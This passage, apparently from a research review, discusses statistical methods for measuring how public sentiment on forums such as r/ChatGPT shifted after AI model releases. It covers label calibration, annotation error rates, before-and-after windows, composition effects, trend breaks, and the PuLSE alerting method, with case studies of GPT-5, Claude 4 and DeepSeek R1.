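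Researchers don't know in advance which kinds of post will get inaccurate probabilities. *MCGrad* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds combinations of features for which the probabilities are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats the process because each correction can create new errors elsewhere. The paper warns that this can make the probabilities worse when the relationship between the features and the true label changes. New slang could cause that problem, and calibrating on old posts would not reveal it. The paper also leaves the use of text data for future research.

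*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) found that one calibration worked well across countries but could fail across subject areas, since AI-generated images may be more common in art than in home decor even among images with the same score. It proposes a statistical test for such differences to check whether a shared calibration is good enough. A release study could use the same kind of test to compare precision before and after a release.

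These methods need probabilities, which researchers can get by asking a language model how confident it is. Recent models' answers are fairly reliable. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 language models with a cheaper model built for labelling decisions. Three frontier Claude models had the most reliable confidence scores. For the best of them, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the cheaper model.

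### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They ran 18 language models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, which is also what a before-and-after comparison tests.

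For each hypothesis, the researchers compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if only one set of labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. They calculated the overall error rate by averaging the rate for hypotheses with a real difference and the rate for those without one.

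The overall rate of wrong conclusions was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Choosing conclusions at random would have given a rate of about 62%, so the models were better than guessing, but by less than their accuracy might suggest.

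High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Results close to the usual significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. Researchers could also manipulate results through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one.

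The researchers then tested whether human labels could help. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels gave 30% to 38%, because a few human labels can't offset the errors in thousands of model labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false positives to about the level of human labels alone, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall error rate was about 20%, the lowest average of any approach.

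Some of these errors are minor, because a result can count as wrong if it moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it, even if the estimated difference barely changed. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about the value of model labels when researchers already have human ones. They argue that combining model labels with a small validation sample often gives more precise estimates than the sample alone. They agree that uncorrected labels are unsafe, and found that changing the model or prompt could change the size, sign and significance of results in finance and political economy.

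The answer probably depends on how good the labels are. Average F1 scores in the tasks that Baumann and colleagues studied ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.8, and poor labels add little. The Reddit classifier was right about whether a post was negative for 137 of the 150 posts, or 91%. At that accuracy, model labels should help considerably. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting a change after a release the size of GPT-5's, with the human labels split evenly between the two periods and a starting share of 32.7%:

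| Total human labels | True change | Human labels only | With prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 points | 24% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 12.1 points | 98% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3 points | 6% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 17% | 34% |

Using only 100 human labels would rarely produce a false alarm, but it would miss a change as large as GPT-5's about three times out of four. Even combining 1,000 human labels with the model's would miss a 3-point change about two times out of three.

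## Measuring change around a release and raising alerts

Label shares go up and down every week, with or without a release. Researchers use three main designs to decide whether a release changed the shares: comparing a fixed period before the release with one after it, fitting a trend that may jump or bend at the release date, or monitoring new posts as they arrive and raising an alert when a share has grown.

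### Before-and-after windows

Rahimzadeh and colleagues use the first design. For each release, they calculate:

change = (labelled posts after ÷ all posts after) − (labelled posts before ÷ all posts before)

The release day counts as the first day of the later window. Both windows last 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 104 for Google, 131 for xAI, 64 for Meta and 25 for DeepSeek. For every company except OpenAI, the length is the shortest gap between two of its releases, so that a window doesn't run past the next release. OpenAI's is the second-shortest gap, because it released GPT-4.1 and o3 only days apart.

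A chi-squared test then checks whether the mix of positive, neutral and negative posts changed. It compares the actual counts with those expected if the mix had stayed the same:

χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose that of 1,000 posts before a release, 200 are positive, 420 neutral and 380 negative, and that of 1,000 posts after it, 200 are positive, 360 neutral and 440 negative. If sentiment had not changed, we would expect 200 positive, 390 neutral and 410 negative posts in each window. The formula gives a χ² of 9.0. With three labels and two windows, the p-value is e^(−χ²/2), or 0.011 here, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 90 comparisons. The researchers also test the positive and negative shares separately, and use simulation when a window has too few posts for the formula to be reliable.

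Here are eight of the 35 releases. The margins are new calculations, which assume that 40% of posts are negative and that every post is independent.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) | 95% margin for negative change | p-value for the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 | ±2.5 | 0.153 |
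| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 | ±1.5 | <0.001 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 | ±1.9 | <0.001 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 | ±3.4 | <0.001 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 | ±2.5 | <0.001 |
| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 | ±2.8 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 | ±9.0 | <0.001 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 | ±5.7 | <0.001 |

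The mix of labels shifted significantly for 17 of the 35 releases. The researchers did not correct for running 35 tests, but chance alone would produce only about two significant results at the 5% level. Thirteen of the 17 have p-values below 0.001 and would remain significant even under a strict correction that divides the 5% threshold by 35. Chance variation between individual posts therefore poorly explains most of these shifts.

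A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a change. Given the margin of error for GPT-4o, the change in its negative share could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 4. DeepSeek V2 had only six posts in each window, so its 33-point rise in negative share amounts to two posts, which is too few for a significant result.

Even when a change is significant, its size may be uncertain. The 16-point rise after DeepSeek R1 is the largest in the table, but with only 119 posts from before the release, the plausible range is about 7 to 25 points. We can't tell from these data whether R1's reception was worse than GPT-5's.

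Averages across a company's releases are even weaker evidence. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that, on average, Anthropic's releases raised the positive share by 3.0 points and lowered the negative share by 4.4 points. These figures match the individual results only when excluding Claude 2, which had ten posts before its release. Including it would reduce the average positive change to 1.1 points.

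A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether changes tend to go in one direction. For OpenAI's eight releases after ChatGPT, it gives p-values of 0.46 for the positive share and 0.25 for the negative share. For Anthropic's six remaining releases, the p-values are 0.09 and 0.16. Six releases are too few to establish that Anthropic's launches reliably please people.

### What the margins leave out

The margins above are calculated as if each post were a separate draw from a fixed pool of opinion. But an outage or a viral screenshot can prompt dozens of similar complaints in a day, and some people post more than once, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Repeat posting is probably the smaller problem, since the average user in the r/ChatGPT study posted only 1.5 times in three years.

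The usual way to allow for bursts is to multiply the variance by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (posts per group − 1) × correlation within a group

Around GPT-5, there were about 180 posts a day. Suppose that events push the underlying negative share up or down by about 5 points from day to day, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.01 between posts on the same day. The design effect would be 1 + 179 × 0.01, or about 2.8, and the margins of error would be multiplied by its square root, about 1.7. The margin for GPT-5 would go from ±1.5 points to ±2.5, which is still small compared with the 10.3-point rise. GPT-4.1 had about as many posts a day, and its 2.5-point fall in the negative share would become borderline. Moods that last for weeks would widen the margins further.

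A long-term trend can also look like the effect of a release. Over three years, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models rose by about 0.12 points a week. The midpoints of OpenAI's two windows are 46 days apart, so that trend would add roughly 0.8 points to the change at every release. It accounts for little of the rise after GPT-5 but half of the 1.6-point rise after GPT-4o.

#### Neighbouring releases that share a window

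A drawback of the rule for choosing window lengths is that the same posts can be counted both after one release and before another. This happens when a company's window is as long as the gap between the two releases. For example, the table lists the same 2,695 posts after Claude 4.1 and before Claude 4.5, which came out 55 days apart. The published counts contain one such pair for each of the six companies, and eight of the 17 significant releases are in these pairs.

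When the period after one release is also the period before the next, a bad spell in it makes the first release look worse and the second look better. The negative share rose by 6.4 points after Claude 4.1 and fell by 7.7 after Claude 4.5. From the 55 days before Claude 4.1 to the 55 days after Claude 4.5, it fell by only 1.3 points, with a margin of about ±2.6. The positive share ended 3.5 points higher, so there may have been some real improvement, but most of the apparent success of Claude 4.5 was a return to normal. The negative share followed the same pattern for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, rising by 5.6 points and then falling by 6.7.

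Some reversal is expected even if releases have no effect. If the shares in three successive windows vary independently with equal variance, the first change and the second have a correlation of −0.5, because the middle window's share is added in the first and subtracted in the second. GPT-5.1 has a milder version of this problem because its earlier window began less than a week after GPT-5's later window ended. Its 4.3-point improvement is therefore measured from a period when people were still unhappy about GPT-5.

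The windows for GPT-4.1 and o3 overlap almost completely, so the two results come from nearly the same posts and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

#### Shorter windows and placebo dates

Long windows include more posts but also more unrelated events. The later window for Google's Gemini 2.5 covers 104 days, during which the company replaced the model with a new version and held its annual developer conference. Rahimzadeh and colleagues repeated their theme comparisons for six releases with shorter windows and correlated the resulting changes with those from the original windows. At 60% of the original length, every correlation was at least 0.73. At 20%, the correlation was 0.78 for GPT-5, but 0.30 for Claude 4 and 0.28 for DeepSeek R1, which had only 24 posts left from before its release.

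The agreement is partly automatic, because the shorter windows are contained in the longer ones. The check also covered themes but not sentiment, so it doesn't show whether the 10.3-point rise after GPT-5 would be larger or smaller over nine days.

A placebo test would help with several of these problems, because bursts, moods and trends would affect the placebo dates too. Researchers would pick, say, 200 dates on which a company released nothing, calculate the same before-and-after change for each, and count how many of those changes were at least as large as the one after a real release. If 30 of the 200 dates had changes of at least 2.5 points, a change of that size after GPT-4.1 would be unremarkable. OpenAI releases so many models that it would be difficult to find enough quiet dates, and nearby dates would share posts. Even a few dozen dates would help, though.

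#### When different people are posting

A share can also change because different people are posting, which is called a composition effect. This is a particular risk for DeepSeek R1 because so many newcomers joined the discussion. Researchers can measure this effect if they know who wrote each post.

Uchiba and Miyazaki (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon*, did this for a social network made up of many independently run servers. They chose 1,002 accounts whose profiles indicated that the owner researched or studied mathematics, then followed the same list throughout. From July to September 2026, the share of these accounts' posts about AI and mathematics that raised social or institutional concerns, such as corporate influence, rose by 23.4 points, with each active account counted equally. The rise splits into four parts:

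| Source of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| Accounts active in both months raised these concerns more often | +4.3 |
| Those accounts made up a smaller part of the total | −10.2 |
| Accounts active only in September | +33.1 |
| Accounts active only in July | −3.8 |
| Total | +23.4 |

Only 4.3 of the 23.4 points came from the same accounts raising these concerns more often. A fixed list of accounts therefore doesn't prevent composition effects, since different people on the list post in different months. The same calculation would be hard on r/ChatGPT, where roughly half of each day's posts come from people who have never posted there before.

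### Long-term trends

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also estimate how each company's sentiment changed over the whole period. They use the Theil–Sen method, which calculates the slope between every pair of weeks and takes the median. When releases cause brief spikes, this is a better choice than an ordinary least-squares line. If the negative share is 30%, 32%, 50% and 36% in four successive weeks, the six slopes are −14, 2, 2, 2, 10 and 18 points a week, so the median is 2. A least-squares line would rise by 3.6 points a week because of the spike in the third week.

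The slopes are in percentage points per week. They are labeled per month in the published table's caption, but the totals are consistent only with weekly slopes. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.001; the other slopes are not significant.

| Company | Weeks of data | Positive slope | Negative slope | Total change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 162 | −0.008 | +0.117* | +18.8 |
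| Google | 141 | −0.007 | +0.101* | +14.6 |
| Anthropic | 100 | +0.111* | −0.127* | −14.0 |
| Meta | 140 | +0.089* | −0.019 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek | 53 | −0.031 | +0.169 | +8.8 |
| xAI | 52 | +0.003 | +0.005 | +0.3 |

Posts about OpenAI and Google became more negative, mostly because fewer were neutral. Only Anthropic had both a significant rise in its share of positive posts and a significant fall in its share of negative posts. Positive posts about its models first outnumbered negative ones in the week of 20 October 2025 and stayed ahead through December. DeepSeek has the steepest negative slope, but the slope isn't significant, and R1 dominates the company's single year of data.

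The weekly shares aren't independent, so Rahimzadeh and colleagues treat the slopes as descriptive. Anthropic's early shares are especially uncertain. The 55 days before Claude 3 had only 88 usable posts, about 11 a week, and a share based on 11 posts has a margin of error of almost 30 percentage points. The method gives those weeks the same weight as later weeks with hundreds of posts.

Trends can show changes that happen outside release windows. The negative share fell by an average of 0.5 points across OpenAI's eight releases after ChatGPT, but rose by almost 19 points over the three years. Most of the rise must have happened between the windows. Some of it came during the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the negative share climbed steadily. A team that looked only at releases could conclude that opinion of OpenAI's models was stable or even improving slightly.

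### Jumps and bends at a release date

The third possibility is to look for a change in the trend at the release date itself. A release can cause a sudden jump, a change in direction, or both. Uchiba and Miyazaki fit two straight lines, one on each side of a release:

share on day x = α + βx + τD + γxD

This method is called regression discontinuity in time. Here x is the number of days since the release, and D is 0 before the release and 1 from the release day on. The slope is β before the release and β + γ after it, and τ is the gap between the two lines on the release day.

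They applied it to OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, using seven days on either side. Posts about AI and mathematics rose from 9.6% of the accounts' posts to 13.6%, and the number of accounts writing about the subject rose from 13 to 28. But the results for specific complaints were unstable. Here is the jump in negative remarks about how AI results are reported and credited:

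| Days on each side | Estimated jump in negative remarks (points) |
|---|---|
| 7 | +13.2 |
| 6 | +10.5 |
| 5 | −3.3 |

The simple average rose by only 1.7 points, from 10.5% before the release to 12.2% after. The estimated jump can be so different because it depends on where the two lines are on the release day, and a line fitted to seven points can shift a lot if one is dropped. The analysis had 54 usable posts before the release and 99 after it. Uchiba and Miyazaki conclude that the increase in this complaint isn't robust. They also note that an advisory group on mathematics and AI published a statement about the release on the same day, so even a stable jump wouldn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's announcement.

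Longer records make changes in direction easier to estimate. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI companions, around the release of GPT-5. They scored 41,867 posts and comments for valence, meaning how pleasant the words are, and calculated daily averages. The immediate jump was small, but valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and fell by 0.00033 a day afterwards. Comparing averages before and after the release could miss this change, because a series that rises and then falls can have the same average before and after its peak.

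How Lee and colleagues collected posts could explain part of the reversal. Reddit's API gave them up to 1,000 of the forum's highest-scoring posts and up to 1,000 of its newest, and they added others by looking up users. They did this between October and December 2025, so the newest posts probably date mostly from after GPT-5's release, while more of the earlier ones come from the highest-scoring list. If high-scoring posts are more cheerful than ordinary ones, the forum's mood would seem to worsen even if it hadn't. Collecting every post from the period would avoid this problem.

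#### Twelve allowed dates

Dai and colleagues model the share of posts on each theme as a line that can bend on certain dates but cannot jump:

share on day t = β₀ + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

Each τⱼ is a release date, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. The term max(0, t − τⱼ) is zero until the release and then grows by one a day. Suppose a theme holds steady at 0.6% of posts until GPT-4o's release, when its slope rises by 0.004 percentage points a day. If the slope doesn't change again, the theme would reach 2.6% of posts 500 days later.

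A program chooses the bends from 12 OpenAI launches between March 2023 and August 2025. It adds bends one at a time until another would improve the fit by less than 1%. It then drops any that make very little difference. The researchers repeated this on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the bends that appeared in at least half of the resamples.

The trend for the therapy theme bent upwards at GPT-4o's release in 79 of the 100 resamples. The same happened in 74 resamples for stories about ChatGPT's positive impact on someone's life, and in 63 for the attachment theme. The trend for posts about whether AI is conscious bent upwards at the next allowed date, the release of Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July 2024, but in only 53 resamples.

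Because the program could choose from only a few dates, these figures measure how much the result depends on which posts were sampled, not how precisely the data identify the date. The allowed dates on either side of GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024 are 10 January and 30 July, so a bend that happened between about mid-March and late June would probably be assigned to GPT-4o. In that period, OpenAI also added a memory feature to ChatGPT (April 2024), which could plausibly have made people more attached to it. The 30-day averaging also blurs the timing by several weeks.

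Letting the program choose any date would be a useful check. If the best-fitting date for the therapy theme fell within a few weeks of 13 May, the case for GPT-4o as the cause would be stronger. If April fitted equally well, the data couldn't separate the effect of GPT-4o from that of the memory feature. The statistical model also fits brief spikes poorly, such as the week of complaints about GPT-5, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

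#### What a causal claim would need

Dai and colleagues state that they aren't making a formal causal claim about GPT-4o. Such a claim would require estimating what people would have posted without the release. Researchers usually do this by extending the earlier trend, which works only if that trend would have continued and nothing else changed at about the same time. It also requires that people didn't change what they posted in anticipation of the release, and that researchers either count any change in who was posting as part of the effect or remove it.

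A comparison group can help with events that affect everyone:

estimated effect = change for the released model − change for a comparison model over the same dates

But finding a suitable comparison is hard when companies release models so often. Claude is a poor comparison for GPT-5 because Anthropic released Claude 4.1 two days earlier and had problems of its own in the following weeks. The negative share rose by 10.3 points for OpenAI and by 6.4 for Anthropic over similar dates. Subtracting Anthropic's rise would leave an effect of only 3.9 points, which would understate the backlash against GPT-5. A better comparison would combine several chatbots that had no release or major fault during those weeks.

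Repeated releases could provide stronger evidence than any single one. If companionship posts rose each time a company made its chatbot warmer and fell each time the company made it colder, with several months between changes, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Companies could also give a new model to a random half of users first and compare what the two halves post or report, though outside researchers can't arrange this themselves.

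### Monitoring posts as they arrive

The designs so far require researchers to wait until the later period is over. Dai and colleagues also propose PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation), a method for checking posts every day and raising an alert when a theme has grown. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on an initial set of posts to find themes. The researchers used the first 16 weeks of r/ChatGPT and 64 themes.
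2. Choose the themes to monitor and record how common each has been so far.
3. Each day, test whether the autoencoder still describes new posts about as well as it described the old ones. If it doesn't, retrain it on all the posts to date and choose the themes again.
4. Each day, test whether any monitored theme has become more common than its baseline, plus a tolerance. If one has, alert a person, who decides what to do.
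5. When a company releases a model, restart the tests if a fresh comparison would be useful.

The method retrained itself three times in the historical data, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The first retraining added themes for ChatGPT's plugins and API, and the last replaced a theme about Google's Bard with one about Gemini, Bard's new name.

#### Why the tests can run every day

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. Someone who repeats a 5% test ten times as data accumulate has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain. PuLSE uses always-valid tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

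The test works like a series of bets that a theme has grown. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it every day:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + bet × (today's share − threshold)]

Take a simplified example in which 2% of posts have been about therapy and the researchers want an alert if the share exceeds 3%. They set the bet at 5. If the daily share rises to 5%, the evidence grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × (0.05 − 0.03), or 1.10, each day. They raise an alert when it reaches 20, which takes 32 days:

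| Day | Daily share of 5% | Daily share of 3% | Daily share of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 32 | 21.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

Real shares vary from day to day, so with about 107 posts a day the alert could easily come a week earlier or later.

The threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5%. If the true share is at or below 3%, each day's bet is fair or unfavourable, so the evidence score is expected to stay level or shrink. If the test ran on 1,000 forums where the share never exceeded 3%, their scores would start at a combined 1,000, and the expected total would never rise above that. If more than 50 forums were expected to reach 20, stopping the test on each forum when its score got there would produce an expected total above 1,000, which is impossible. The argument holds for any number of days, as long as the researchers set each day's bet before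 seeing that day's posts. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

Restarting the test at a release can lead to a faster alert. In the example, thirty days at 2% would shrink the evidence to 0.21. If the share then rose to 5%, an alert would take 48 more days without a restart, compared with 32 with one.

PuLSE's settings differ from the example. It raises an alert when the evidence reaches 10, which allows a 10% chance of a false alarm. It sets the threshold only 5% above the baseline, so a 2% baseline gives a threshold of 2.1%. The size of each bet depends on earlier days' results and is capped at 1. With these settings, a rise from 2% to 5% would take at least 81 days to trigger an alert. Larger bets would still be valid for a rare theme and would often raise the alert sooner.

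The 5% tolerance is also smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline. A share of 2% measured on 60,000 posts, roughly what r/ChatGPT had by April 2024, has a margin of about 0.11 percentage points either way, while the tolerance adds only 0.10. The test treats the measured baseline as exact, so if it is slightly too low, an alert can occur even though the true share hasn't changed.

#### How early the alert would have come

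Dai and colleagues ran PuLSE on the historical posts as if they were arriving day by day. The set of themes from the April 2024 retraining included one about relying on AI emotionally as a therapist or confidant. The date of the alert depends on how many themes PuLSE monitors at once, because it divides the 10% false-alarm rate among them:

| Themes monitored | Evidence needed for an alert | Date of alert |
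|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 October 2024 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 November 2024 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 November 2024 |
| 64 | 640 | 17 December 2024 |

Restarting the test on the day of GPT-4o's release would have shifted the alerts by at most a day. Even the earliest alert would have come more than five months after the release, though still about six months before the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering drew wide public attention to its behaviour.

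Dai and colleagues picked the themes closest to therapy by hand, after their study of all three years had shown that therapy posts increased. Someone choosing themes in April 2024, without that hindsight, might have picked education, jobs or misinformation. Monitoring all 64 themes removes the advantage of hindsight in choosing themes, so December is a fairer estimate than October of what PuLSE would have achieved without it.

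The result also depends on how well the themes describe the posts. The first set, from March 2023, had a theme explicitly about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but it never triggered an alert, even when it was the only theme monitored. In the second set, the nearest theme was medical and psychological advice, and its alerts came between late November 2024 and the end of May 2025, depending on the setup. The third set worked much better. PuLSE's own accuracy test triggered the retraining that produced this set, so its creation didn't depend on hindsight, although the researchers had chosen the test's settings.

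An alert means that a theme has grown, but someone still has to decide whether the growth matters. A theme about gratitude toward ChatGPT would have triggered an alert as early as 25 October 2024, at almost the same time as the therapy theme, and Dai and colleagues doubt that anyone would have considered it important then. Themes about AI consciousness and spirituality would mostly have followed in early 2025. With a tolerance of only 5%, many harmless themes would probably trigger alerts too. The 10% limit on false alarms applies only to whether a theme grew, so it does not limit alerts about trivial growth.

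OpenAI had also recognised the possibility of emotional reliance before any of these alerts. Its GPT-4o safety report, published in August 2024, had a section on the subject and described testers using language that might indicate a bond with the model. In late 2024, PuLSE could have added public evidence that such use was growing. That would have been useful to outsiders, who had little evidence beyond anecdotes.

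A fairer test would apply the method to new posts as they appear. Dai and colleagues have a website that updates their results with new posts every day. If they published the list of monitored themes and the settings in advance, and kept a record of every alert, others could later count how many alerts pointed to something important and how many were trivial, and identify which problems the method missed.

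## Working out what people were reacting to

A significant shift after a release, or an alert about a growing theme, doesn't show what people were reacting to. On release day a company may change the model, who can use it, what it costs and which older models remain available. Outages and news about the company can follow within days. Any of these can make posts more negative, and only some of them concern the model's abilities.

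Rahimzadeh and colleagues look for causes in two steps. They compare how common each theme was before and after a release, using the themes from concept induction. They then read 20 random posts from each of the themes that rose or fell most. These are their main results for six releases:

| Release | Themes that rose (points) | What the posts were about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expectation Gap (+19.4) | Demonstrated features that users didn't have yet |
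| Claude 4 | Integration & Automation (+6.2), Coding Productivity (+5.6) | Claude Code |
| DeepSeek R1 | Feature Expectation Gap (+14.9), Model Comparison & Evaluation (+11.2) | Outages, and praise for the engineering |
| Grok 3 | Feature Expectation Gap (+9.8) | "Truth-seeking" claims, usage limits, faults |
| Claude 4.1 | Performance Decline Perception (+6.8) | A fault that Anthropic acknowledged |
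| GPT-5 | Performance Decline Perception (+9.3), Feature Removal Frustration (+6.8) | Broken workflows and the loss of GPT-4o |

The last column is based on small samples. If 14 of the 20 posts fit an explanation, the true fraction for that theme could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. But reading the posts is essential, because theme names can mislead. For example, "Feature Expectation Gap" rose after both R1 and Grok 3, mostly because of failed access for R1 and for a mixture of reasons for Grok 3.

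### A demo and a coding tool

OpenAI's launch presentation for GPT-4o in May 2024 showed the model holding a live spoken conversation, with interruptions, and responding to a phone's camera. Many of these features were missing or limited when users got the model. Posts about access rose by 7.1 points, as did posts about pricing and limits, because people were trying to work out who would get the features, when, and on which plan. One paying user said they asked the model every day whether it could use the camera yet. The additional complaints about unmet expectations were therefore about abilities people had seen but couldn't try, so they are weak evidence of how well the available model worked.

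A theme called "Emotional Anthropomorphic Engagement" also rose, by 8.2 points. Some of these posts compared the new voice to the film *Her* or discussed the controversy over "Sky", a voice that the actor Scarlett Johansson said resembled hers. The rise may therefore not be the start of the attachment that Dai and colleagues found on r/ChatGPT.

Claude 4 came out in May 2025, as Anthropic made Claude Code generally available. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute the favourable reception to the fit between the model and the tool. In their samples, mentions of Claude Code rose from 13 in 100 posts before the release to 64 in 100 after it. But they drew the first sample from themes that were shrinking and the second from themes that were growing, and three of the five growing themes were about coding or automation. Samples chosen this way would probably show a jump even if people mentioned Claude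 Code equally often in both periods. Random samples from the two periods would be a fairer test.

Old complaints also faded. Before the release, users were unhappy about the previous model's declining quality and about Max, an expensive subscription. The negative share fell by 10.5 points after the release, but the positive share rose by only 5.3, so the neutral share must have risen by about as much as the positive one. A better model, a useful new tool (Claude Code) and the fading of old complaints could each produce this pattern. Researchers could test whether Claude Code contributed by leaving out posts that mention it. If the negative share fell just as much among the remaining posts, Claude Code would be a poor explanation for the drop.

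### DeepSeek R1 and the composition effect

R1 had the largest rise in negative posts of any release with a reasonable amount of data, although many people admired the model. Posts comparing it with other models rose by 11.2 points and were the most favourable of the growing themes. In these posts, users praised its technical ability and its performance for the price. Other users complained that it refused to discuss politically sensitive subjects or deleted its answers. Many couldn't get it to respond. One user called DeepSeek impressive but complained in the same post of error after error.

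The crowd had also changed, so some or all of the rise could be a composition effect. Its possible size is easy to work out. If r is the fraction of later posts written by people from the earlier crowd, then:

change in negative share = r × (change among the earlier crowd) + (1 − r) × (newcomers' negative share − the earlier crowd's share before the release)

Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 to 2,253, so if the earlier posters kept posting at the same rate, they wrote about 5% of the later posts. Even if none of them changed their minds, the whole 16-point rise would occur if the newcomers who wrote the other 95% were 17 points more negative than the earlier posters (0.95 × 17 ≈ 16).

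Even if the people who posted earlier had made only negative posts later, that would account for at most 5 points of the 16-point rise. Newcomers would have to account for at least 11, unless the earlier group had started posting much more often.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other releases:

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Earlier crowd's share of later posts, at a steady rate | Change in negative share (points) | Gap between newcomers and earlier crowd that would explain it |
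|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 119 | 2,253 | 5% | +16.0 | 17 points more negative |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | 18% | +8.0 | 10 points more negative |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | 34% | −10.5 | 16 points less negative |
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | 83% | +10.3 | 62 points more negative |

Claude 4's success could therefore also be a composition effect. If Claude Code attracted programmers who were happier than the existing users, the negative share would have fallen even if nobody's opinion of Claude had improved. The extra posts alone don't explain the reaction to GPT-5 well, because the people who wrote them would have to be 62 points more negative than everyone else.

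The calculation is only a rough guide, because the number of posts can stay steady even when many of the people posting have changed, especially on r/ChatGPT, where most users post only once. Comparing the same authors before and after a release would be a better test, but for R1 there are only 119 earlier posts, so there would be very few authors to compare.

Because of the composition effect, the 16-point rise doesn't show that existing users turned against DeepSeek. The complaints were still real, since people who tried R1 for the first time and got only errors had a bad experience.

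### Grok's owner and Claude's bug

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had promoted Grok 3 as "maximally truth-seeking". After its release in February 2025, users argued about whether it lived up to that claim, whether xAI was censoring it, and what it would say about Musk. Musk came up repeatedly in the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues read, but none of the five themes that grew most was about him, so anyone who looked only at the theme counts would have missed one of the most distinctive parts of the reaction.

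The window after Grok 3's release also lasted 131 days, long enough to include Musk's public falling-out with President Trump in June. Posts about that dispute could affect the Grok 3 figures without being about anything xAI had released. The researchers call the reception divided because the positive and negative shares both rose, but only the negative rise was statistically significant, so the evidence for extra enthusiasm is weak.

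Later events matter even more for Claude 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025. The theme that grew most was a perceived decline in performance, and 80% of the posts on that theme were negative. Anthropic acknowledged a fault in the model that lasted from 28 to 31 August, more than three weeks after the release. Some users said the problem continued after Anthropic marked it as fixed. The company's new weekly usage limits took effect around the same time.

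If opinion didn't change until 28 August, the negative share must have averaged about 11 points higher over the remaining 32 days to produce the 6.4-point rise across the 55-day window. A daily chart would show whether the rise came then or at the release. An early rise wouldn't necessarily mean the model was bad, because some users expected it to deteriorate. When it was released, one advised others to save screenshots as proof, expecting Anthropic to quietly make it worse.

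Some users say in their posts what they are reacting to. After the release of Gemini 2.5, for example, users complained specifically about the version that Google had swapped in on 6 May. Such posts are better evidence about a cause than complaints linked to it only by when they were posted.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, after users protested. People could be unhappy about the new model, about losing the old one, or about not being asked.

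Dai and colleagues counted the themes in the 4,898 posts that r/ChatGPT received in the first week. These were the four most common:

| Theme | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration with or hatred of a product version | 598 | 12.2% |
| Pricing, and free versus paid plans | 582 | 11.9% |
| Removal of GPT-4o and loss of control | 552 | 11.3% |
| Lost, deleted or missing conversations | 370 | 7.6% |

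At least one of the three complaints other than pricing appeared in 1,332 posts (27.2%). Of these, 406 (30.5%) involved emotional attachment or support. This total includes 164 posts that also had a therapy or companionship label. A search for smaller themes within the complaints added 169 posts that criticised limits on the models' emotional behaviour or described companion-like relationships, and 73 that expressed grief or emotional loss.

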